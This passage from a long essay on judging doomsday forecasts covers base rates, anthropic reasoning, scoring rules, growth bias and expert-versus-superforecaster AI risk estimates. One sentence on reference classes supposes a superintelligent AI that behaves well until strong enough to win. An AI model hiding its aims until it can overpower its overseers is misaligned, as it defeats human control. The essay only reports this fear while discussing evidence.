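If people repeat warnings of doom because the story appeals to them, a sceptic can disregard those warnings, but the claim is still as probable as it was before the warnings. To lower the probability from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the sceptic would need a likelihood ratio of about 1/4, which means that people would have to warn four times as often about harmless technologies as about dangerous ones. Human fascination with doom implies only that people will warn about both.

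Palladium gives some reason to think that the ratio for popular fear is close to 1. It argues that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply, and that some scenarios, such as engineered pandemics, never caused as much public anxiety as nuclear war or pollution. It attributes the difference partly to how well each danger fits a story about industrial civilisation destroying itself through pride, and partly to which causes the ablest activists chose. If so, we can infer little about a danger's size from how many people fear it, and a danger that few people fear may be just as serious.

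Evidence about the mechanism is different because it doesn't depend on what people like to hear. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. A sceptic could have left the credence at 2 percent on the grounds that people are always afraid of pollution. In 1987 a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole over Antarctica and measured sharp drops in ozone where a reactive chlorine compound increased. Suppose this result had a 90 percent chance if chlorine was destroying the ozone, and a 5 percent chance if the cause was something else, such as unusual movements of air. The ratio is 18, so the odds rise from 1:49 to 18:49 and the credence to 27 percent. A second, independent finding with a ratio of 10 would raise it to 79 percent.

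Examining a mechanism can also make a warning less credible. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described a "cobalt bomb" that would spread long-lasting radioactive fallout, and many people came to fear that a nuclear war would poison the whole planet. Palladium argues that weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. It is also dismissive of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and cause famine. Smoke from the oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise that high. Smoke from Canadian wildfires did reach the stratosphere in 2017, but Palladium reports that it cleared much faster than the models predicted. This evidence is more mixed than Palladium suggests, because the 2017 fires supported the claim that smoke can rise that far, and the Gulf War fires are an imperfect test since oil wells burn differently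 from cities.

### Two hundred failed dates

Sceptics can try to turn the record of failure into a number. Laplace's rule of succession, which Ines applied to her solar storms, gives the next case a probability of

**1/(n + 2)**

after n failures and no successes. After 200 failed dates, the next one gets 1/202, or about 0.5 percent.

The rule comes from assuming that every prediction has the same unknown chance p of coming true, and that before any evidence p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure makes high values of p less credible. The average of p, weighted by that probability, is

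**∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)**

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

When n is 0, the formula gives 1/2. Someone who used it before the first prophecy would have expected the world to end with a probability of 50 percent. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, identifies this as the rule's main problem. The study, from 2021, estimates when researchers will build AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply, and it replaces Laplace's 1/2 with a starting chance that the forecaster has to defend. If the starting chance is 1/X, then in the version that Davidson prefers, the chance after n failures is

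**1/(X + n)**

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2, and 200 failures reduce its estimate about a hundredfold, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 202. If a forecaster instead starts by giving a dated prophecy a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true, the same 200 failures lower that chance only to 1 in 1,200, or from 0.1 percent to about 0.08 percent. The long record mainly refutes the strange assumption that prophecies start out as likely to be right as wrong, and it barely changes the estimate of anyone who already thought they were nearly worthless.

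Davidson found a similar effect with AI. From the same history of more than sixty years without success, Laplace's rule gave a 20 percent chance of such a system by 2036, while a starting chance of 1/300 a year gave 4 percent.

The 200 dates aren't independent either. Jensen and his deputy made twenty predictions between them, and other prophets recalculated from the same verses after each failure. If the whole list came from only twenty methods, and each counts as one failure, Laplace's rule gives the next method a 1/22 chance of being right, or about 4.5 percent. The estimate depends heavily on what we count as a single case, so this figure isn't a reason to take prophecy more seriously.

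### Which past cases to count

Even a perfect count of failed prophecies would mainly be evidence about prophecy. A warning from an engineer who has tested transformers belongs with other engineers' warnings, which have a different record. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares several reference classes that could supply a starting estimate of the danger from superhuman AI. The table lists some of them alongside the dates of religious doomsday predictions.

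| Reference class | What counts as a "yes" | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 failed dates, mostly religious | The world ends on the next date | 0.5% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Humanity dies out | 0 to 0.06% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Humanity dies out | 0.6 to 6.3% |
| Major inventions | Society is transformed | 1.3 to 17.8% |
| Arrival of a far more capable species | Another species dies out | 0 to 67% |

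For the two classes of inventions, Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) after n cases without a catastrophe. After ten harmless inventions, this is 4.5 percent, compared with 8.3 percent under Laplace's rule. Since no invention has wiped out humanity, the estimate depends almost entirely on which formula the forecaster uses and how many inventions seem threatening enough to include. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that both choices are subjective and calls the exercise rough.

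Combining the classes in different ways gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a new set of cases that favours its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the comparison at least shows which cases a high or low estimate depends on. For example, people who worry most about AI tend to rely on what humans did to other animals.

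The cases in a good reference class share the cause that would produce the outcome. The comparison with animals includes a large gap in ability, which is what worries people about AI, but animals didn't design humans and couldn't test them in advance. The comparison with inventions includes design and testing, but no earlier invention could make its own plans. Religious doomsday predictions involve neither a gap in ability nor design and testing. They are relevant to AI only if AI forecasters reason as the prophets did, for instance by fitting events to a date after the fact.

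The past outcomes also have to match the one being predicted. New technologies have transformed society several times, which supports a belief in transformation much better than a belief in catastrophe. Sceptics sometimes cite the world's survival as evidence against a warning of a smaller disaster. The Black Death and the Second World War each killed tens of millions of people without ending civilisation, and a person who had warned of either would have been right to do so.

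Citing a single false alarm provides almost no evidence against a new warning. Everyone already knows that some alarms are false, and a sceptic who looks for an example is bound to find one.

### Whether anyone could have recorded the end

If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would have been left to record it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to a sceptic who had compared fears of AI to messianic prophecy, argues that the failed predictions should therefore reassure us very little. It relies on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argues that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers, because we base our estimates on the record that survivors can see.

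Their main example is a supervolcano with a 50 percent chance of erupting in any period and a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors when it does. Humanity gets through a period either because there is no eruption (0.5) or because there is one and people survive it (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Among the periods that people survive, the share with an eruption is therefore

**0.05/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1/11**

The eruption rate in the survivors' records will typically be 5.5 times lower than the true chance, so it seems that survivors should multiply the recorded rate by 5.5.

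Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees with the calculation but not with the conclusion. People who have survived many periods have also learned that eruptions are probably rare, since otherwise they would almost certainly be dead. Suppose they look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. The probability of that history, including surviving the eruption, depends on the true chance of an eruption per period:

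- **If the chance is 1/2:** 11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0005
- **If the chance is 1/11:** 11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039

The evidence favours 1/11 over 1/2 by about 72 to 1. The 0.1 probability of surviving the eruption appears in both lines, so it cancels, and the survivors don't need to adjust their records for the fact that they survived.

Thomas also imagines a Martian studying the Earth. Volcanoes on Earth never threatened the Martian's existence, so the Martian can treat humanity's survival as ordinary evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A human with the same geological records has the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, and Thomas acknowledges that part of the argument depends on that dispute. Still, the argument is a strong reason to treat our survival as evidence about the risk, even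 though we couldn't have observed our own extinction.

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the risk from a new technology, mainly because the technology has had little time to cause extinction. Survival is more informative about older dangers. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and according to Thomas, surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. But this applies only to dangers that were present throughout, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had a 1 percent chance each year of causing human extinction, humanity would still have had a 44 percent chance (0.99⁸¹) of surviving until now.

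Smaller catastrophes leave survivors and records, so they can help us estimate the risk of larger ones. Wars and epidemics come in many sizes, and the smaller ones are more common. If wars or epidemics that could kill everyone were frequent, we would expect history to include several that killed half of humanity, and it includes none. This reasoning is less useful for a danger that might have no small version. Some people who fear superintelligent AI think it would behave well until it was strong enough to win. If they are right, a lack of small disasters would be only weak evidence against a large one.

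### Partly right, or right until people acted

A warning of doom can be partly right, which a simple tally of failed and fulfilled predictions doesn't record. Stanley Baldwin's 1932 warning was right about air attack, as the bombing of London, Dresden and Tokyo showed, but wrong about the end of European civilisation. Palladium reports that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki outgrew their prewar size in only about a decade, and it estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than ten percent of the war's deaths. A Londoner who dismissed the whole warning as another false doomsday would have been right that civilisation would survive, but would have had no shelter during the bombing.

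The efforts to prevent the war failed, so people found out whether Baldwin was right about what bombing could do. Palladium credits fear of modern weapons with helping to create the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship construction. In the 1932 debate, Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, proposed putting civil aviation under international control.

Nobody has run the same test for nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, perhaps because the warnings made leaders more careful, because each side feared retaliation, or because of luck. Palladium maintains that civilisation could recover from a nuclear war that killed a hundred million people. That may be true, but decades without a nuclear war are evidence only of how likely such a war is, not of how much damage it would do.

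Acting on a warning may also prevent the disaster, so if people acted and nothing happened, that is weaker evidence that the danger was false. Suppose a real danger leads to disaster 90 percent of the time if people ignore it and 10 percent of the time if they act, and a false one never does. If people ignore the warning and nothing happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and a credence of 0.5 that the danger is real falls to 0.09. If they act and nothing happens, the ratio is 0.9, and the credence falls only to 0.47.

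Palladium counts pollution among the failed doomsdays and says that the normal operation of industry solved it. But it also says that most wealthy countries required cleaner equipment during the 1970s. If governments passed those laws because people had warned them about smog and poisoned rivers, the improvement isn't evidence that the warnings were wrong. It doesn't prove that the most extreme warnings were right either, since nobody knows how bad the pollution would have become without the laws.

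Any failed prophet can claim that people's actions prevented the disaster, as Dorothy Martin did when the flood she predicted did not come. To make this claim honestly, a person has to show that somebody acted and that the action reduced the cause of the danger. Supporters of the ozone warning can do this, because manufacturers replaced the ozone-depleting gases and chlorine in the upper atmosphere then fell.

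A warning can also hasten what it predicts. According to Palladium, Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence was coming soon inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to start the companies that are now building advanced AI. If so, his warning partly caused the speed of recent progress, and he deserves somewhat less credit for having foreseen it.

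## The opposite error: expecting the present to continue

Ruth, who is sure that the power grids will always hold, has a better record than Tomas. Every January she predicts that no solar storm will cause a long national blackout that year, and so far she has been right. Expecting the present to continue usually earns a record like this, because most years resemble the one before. It is also safe for a person's reputation. People still quote Paul Ehrlich's predictions of famine, but few remember who wrongly predicted an ordinary year, because nearly everyone else made the same mistake. However, the losses from one wrong prediction can exceed everything the correct ones saved.

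### How a useless forecast earns a good score

Forecasting tournaments often grade people by the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

**Brier score = average of (p − o)²**

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering every question with 50 percent scores 0.25. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average score of 0.146 for people predicting AI research milestones on the forecasting site Metaculus.

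Suppose a solar storm blacks out Ruth's country only once in fifty years, in the fiftieth. Ruth gives a blackout a probability of 0 every year, so she scores 0 in 49 years and 1 in the last, an average of 0.02. Ines watches the sun and gives a probability of 0.2 in the five years when it is active, including the last, and 0.001 in the other 45. Her average is 0.016, so she beats Ruth by only 0.004, after trailing her for 49 years.

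Suppose protecting the grid for a year costs $1 million, and a storm does $100 million of damage to an unprotected grid. Protection is worthwhile whenever the probability of a storm that year is above 1 percent. A utility that follows Ines spends $5 million over the fifty years and avoids the damage. One that follows Ruth spends nothing on protection and loses $100 million.

The scores are close because the Brier score squares the error. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

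**q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)**

The forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so people get the best expected score by giving their real credence. But saying 0 percent when the true chance is 2 percent adds only 0.0004, while saying 30 percent when the true chance is 50 percent adds 0.04, a hundred times as much. The logarithmic score, another common rule, penalizes false certainty more heavily and would give Ruth an infinite penalty for the storm.

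### Underestimating growth

Many people who expect the present to continue accept that something is growing but underestimate how large it will become. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a fast-growing series, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

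Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set out the formula that Wagenaar and Sagaria used to describe these guesses. If a quantity starts at κ and grows at a rate ρ, people behave as if its size after t periods were

**ακ(1 + ρ)^(βt)**

A person who estimates accurately has α and β equal to 1. A β below 1 causes the bias by shrinking the exponent, and an α above 1 partly offsets it by raising the whole curve.

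Schonger and Sele ran an experiment on 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. They asked 227 Swiss university students, none of them in science or engineering, to imagine a country with 974 infections and to estimate the number after 30 days without a calculator. Some students read a daily growth rate, and others read the equivalent doubling time.

| Description of the growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who guessed too low |
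|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

Adding the same number of cases every day would have given only about 8,600 in the first row, so the typical student allowed for some acceleration. With α set to 1, the median answer of 15,000 implies a β of about 0.39, as if infections were growing by 9.5 percent a day instead of 26. Doubling times probably helped because they make the arithmetic easier. Thirty days contain ten doublings, which multiply the total by 1,024. Most of the students knew about the bias, since 83 percent of one group and 91 percent of the other thought that most other participants had guessed too low.

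Working in steps helps people estimate exponential growth more than general awareness does. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told Americans that infections were doubling every three days and asked for the total after 15 days. People who first estimated four intermediate totals gave final answers 173 percent higher than people who estimated only the final total, and they were more supportive of social distancing. In another study in the paper, participants underestimated how much the number of cases had grown over the previous five days by 45.7 percent, although they guessed too high for the first three of those days. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, found a similarly strong tendency to underestimate exponential growth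 among German students in November 2020, after months of news about the virus, and a simple explanation reduced it.

Inverting the numbers also helps. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors when they saw a shrinking series instead of a growing one. A forecaster could, for example, track land per person instead of people per square mile.

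These experiments test how well people can work out the result of a known growth rate. A real forecaster also has to judge how long the growth will last, which arithmetic can't settle. Someone with severe exponential growth bias would have predicted the population of 2026 better than von Foerster's formula did.

### Preferring the present, and dismissing the absurd

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current one. In a 1988 study by the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, people given a hypothetical inheritance tended to favour an investment more if the money was already in it than if they inherited cash. Unlike exponential growth bias, status quo bias affects people's choices rather than their predictions. A utility manager could accept Ines's forecast completely and still leave the transformers unprotected, because leaving them as they are requires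 no decision.

Other people reject a conclusion as absurd before they make a forecast. This is a crude use of base rates, since most claims that sound absurd are false and nobody has time to investigate them all. But whether a claim sounds absurd depends on what the listener is used to. A calculator can correct exponential growth bias only for someone willing to do the calculation. Jaron Lanier at least gave engineering reasons for expecting software to stay poor, and other people could examine them.

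### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that set superforecasters against experts who studied catastrophes, working on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters are people chosen for unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, mostly about political and economic events less than two years away. Williams, in a post written with the institute, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part from June through October.

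The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone and explained them in writing.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own.

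According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament had 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. They could win cash if their teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers rewarded long-range forecasts by "reciprocal scoring", in which people are paid for predicting what other participants will say. Superforecasters did better only because they were better at predicting one another. Many of them already knew how the others thought, and rewarding people for anticipating their peers may favour conventional answers.

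The next table gives the median final forecasts for AI, from another post Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe here means more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
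| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts' median estimates for all causes together were a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 percent and 1 percent. Someone who sees a 9 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity does not expect the present to continue as Ruth does. The two groups gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural dangers such as asteroids, about 0.004 percent, and for these a long record supplies a base rate.

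Superforecasters did stay closer to the present on several other subjects. About 71 percent of the world's people lived under autocracies at the time. Superforecasters expected that share to fall to 65.5 percent by 2100, while the experts expected it to fall to 55 percent. Superforecasters gave a self-sustaining space colony a 3 percent chance by 2100, and the experts gave it 12.5 percent. So the experts gave more probability to some hopeful changes as well as to bad ones.

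### Four months of paid argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Forecasts on AI did move somewhat, according to figures that Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). During the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 percent to 3 percent. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, which took them slightly further from the experts' view. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high, compared with twelve times at the start. Karger warned against making much of the change, because news during those months could have caused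 it.

Karger and colleagues find this lack of movement puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were. This fits the idea that they were looking for confirmation, but a person could also honestly expect little danger until AI becomes much stronger.

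The format probably made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled slow written exchanges with teammates they knew only by username, and one waited more than a week for replies. Karger remembered an expert relying on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster answering that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. But a later, more closely guided collaboration also produced little agreement.

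Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. McCluskey found that many other superforecasters took recent progress for the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. They had a real base rate, since people had overpromised about AI for decades. But if McCluskey describes them correctly, they made the mistake of relying on it instead of examining the new systems. He also met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a fraction of the participants.

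The experts may also have been unusual because people who already took extinction seriously were probably more willing to spend months discussing it. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the organisers ask for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave AI a 2 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Some people may have used the list to correct a careless guess, but a follow-up found that several chose the lowest number on it. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them may be smaller. Nobody had tested this when Karger gave the interview,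 which is a reason to trust the ranking of the dangers more than the exact percentages.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that apparently counts different dates for the same event separately. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

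Both groups also underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
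| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. These are likelihood ratios in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying them would favour that view by about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but the same advances in language models led to all four, so the combined ratio is much lower. The experts also gave each result a probability below 50%.

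Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress earlier. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to be about 13 percent by mid-2022, but it was 50 percent. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that superforecasters in the first stage of the tournament gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score would be above 55 percent by 2024. Many had apparently missed that Google's Minerva model had just raised the record from 7 to 50 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

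Participants expected climate technology to change more than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Because the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, they were less wrong about climate technology but more wrong about AI.

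Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This gave the no-change algorithm the same advantage as Ruth, so it did well overall even though assuming no change would have been badly wrong about all four AI results. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

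### The same tests in late 2026

The gold medal that superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance is no longer the highest result. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on that year's Olympiad. MATH and MMLU stopped being useful measures of the best models even earlier. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95 percent on MATH and 92 percent on MMLU in 2024, leaving later models little room to improve.

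People who expected fast progress have done better at predicting test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62 percent, when the result was 82) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (88 percent, when the result was 80.9).

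Their forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests were less accurate. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. Even people who expect rapid change can underestimate it in one area and overestimate it in another.

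### Faster progress and the risk of catastrophe

The superforecasters' misses don't show that the experts were right about extinction. A high test score is evidence of what AI can do, but a forecast of extinction also depends on whether people can control it. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers partly separated these two questions by asking participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour fully and cheaply would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent.

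By their own earlier judgment, superforecasters who now feel sure that such AI is coming should more than quadruple their estimate of the risk, which would still be about 1 percent. They might need to go higher if such AI comes well before 2070, because researchers would have less time to make it safe. Most of the disagreement with the experts would remain, because it is about what happens after such systems exist.

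The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Karger had anticipated this in the interview. He said that a flat line and the start of an exponential curve look much alike, so people who disagree about 2100 may make nearly the same forecasts for the next two years. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

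## How to tell whether a belief still responds to evidence

Nobody will know for decades who was right about human extinction by 2100. We can find out much sooner whether a forecaster's credence responds to new evidence as it should, even if we don't know what the right credence is.

As with Ines and the solar storm, the credence a forecaster expects to hold later should, on average, equal the one they hold now. To see why this always works, let H be the claim, let E be some evidence that may or may not turn up, and write P(H|E) for the probability of H if E turns up:

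**expected later credence = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)**

**= P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)**

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. So if a forecaster can foresee a revision, they should make it now. If Tomas puts the probability that civilisation will collapse at 0.3 but expects next year's news to move his estimate to 0.4, he should say 0.4 today.

A forecaster can know which way their credence will probably move, as long as the expected change is zero. For example, they may have an 80 percent chance of raising it by one percentage point and a 20 percent chance of lowering it by four. Forecasts of disasters often show the opposite pattern, because many quiet years each lower the credence a little and one bad year raises it a lot.

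### Movement and uncertainty

People can pass this check just by claiming that they expect no change. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a stricter test that uses only the record of a person's credences. They measure movement by squaring each change in the credence p and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and 0 when the person is certain. If people update correctly, the two are linked:

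**expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty**

This follows from the martingale property. When a credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

**(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)**

Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero at every step, and so does the total.

Suppose you are about to toss a fair coin twice and want to know whether both tosses will be heads. Your credence starts at 1/4, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to 0 and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, so the movement is 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

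Suppose a forecaster's credence goes 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2. Its movement is 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. Its uncertainty is 0.16 at both the start and the end, so the forecaster has revised the credence four times without becoming more certain. If we found this pattern in many records, we would suspect that forecasters were overreacting to each piece of news or forgetting what they already knew.

The opposite fault is to barely change a forecast until the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster starts 100 questions at 0.5 and gets evidence on each that should raise their credence in one answer to 0.9. They raise it only to 0.6, and that answer turns out to be right on 90 of the questions. Their average movement, including the final jump to certainty, is 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.19, which is less than their initial uncertainty of 0.25. If they had raised their credence to 0.9, the average would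 have been exactly 0.25.

Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that a person who ignores evidence can pass their test, because the record looks like that of a careful person who never saw the evidence. If someone says 0.5 on every question until the answer arrives, and half the answers are yes, the final jump always adds 0.25 to both their movement and their reduction in uncertainty. The test therefore can't detect the most fixed beliefs. If Tomas says 0.7 every year until 2045, his movement and his reduction in uncertainty are both zero. To tell whether he is ignoring evidence, we would need to know what evidence he saw and how far it should have moved him, which is why Tetlock asked experts for their likelihood ratios in advance.

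### What real records show

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large data sets. The last column gives the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty, which should be about 1 if updating is correct.

| Source of the probabilities | Events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world politics, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| An algorithm that estimates each baseball team's chance during a game | 11,753 | 0.93 |
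| Bets on live sport at Betfair, a betting exchange | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20 percent too much. Careless reporting could explain some of this, but the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it. The tendency to move too much also seems to be a lasting trait. Among volunteers who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with money at stake might do better. The Betfair ratio fell to 1.01 when the researchers left out very small bets.

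In simulations, the test detected forgetfulness much more clearly than stubbornness. Each simulated forecaster received 20 clues, each with a 75 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and then learned the answer. The ratio was 2.44 for forgetful forecasters, who partly forgot earlier evidence so that odds of 16 to 1 shrank to 8 to 1 before the next clue, and 0.90 for stubborn ones, who exaggerated earlier evidence so that 16 to 1 grew to 32 to 1.

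A person can also make both errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If this also holds for predictions of catastrophe, a believer might become alarmed at every news story and hardly change their mind when the predicted date passes. The two errors could even average out to a ratio close to 1.

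### Why one person's record proves little

A careful forecaster can have an erratic record through bad luck. If a credence starts at 0.2, Augenblick and Rabin's formula implies that correct updating produces a total movement above 2.18 at most 5 percent of the time. Each swing between 0.2 and 0.5 adds 0.09, so a forecaster would have to make 25 of them before we could reject correct updating at the 5 percent level. The true limit is probably lower because the formula is conservative, but four swings are still far too few.

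A single record of forecasts cannot show that someone updated too little. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a national blackout within the next 50 years, with the same small risk each year. Every quiet year lowers her credence by about one percentage point. If all 50 years are quiet, her total movement (the sum of her squared yearly changes) is only about 0.005, while her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has fallen by 0.25. She has updated perfectly, because the two quantities need to match only on average, and in the other half of cases a blackout would have caused one large jump.

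The test also assumes that a person has one definite credence to report. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability may not be the best way to express it. Its example is a die known to have stars on at least one side and at most four. A person might reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are of rolling a star, and 4/6 when asked how plausible it is. Someone who gave the first answer in March and the second in June would appear to have changed their mind, even though they had learned nothing new about the die.

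### Looking for evidence that would change minds

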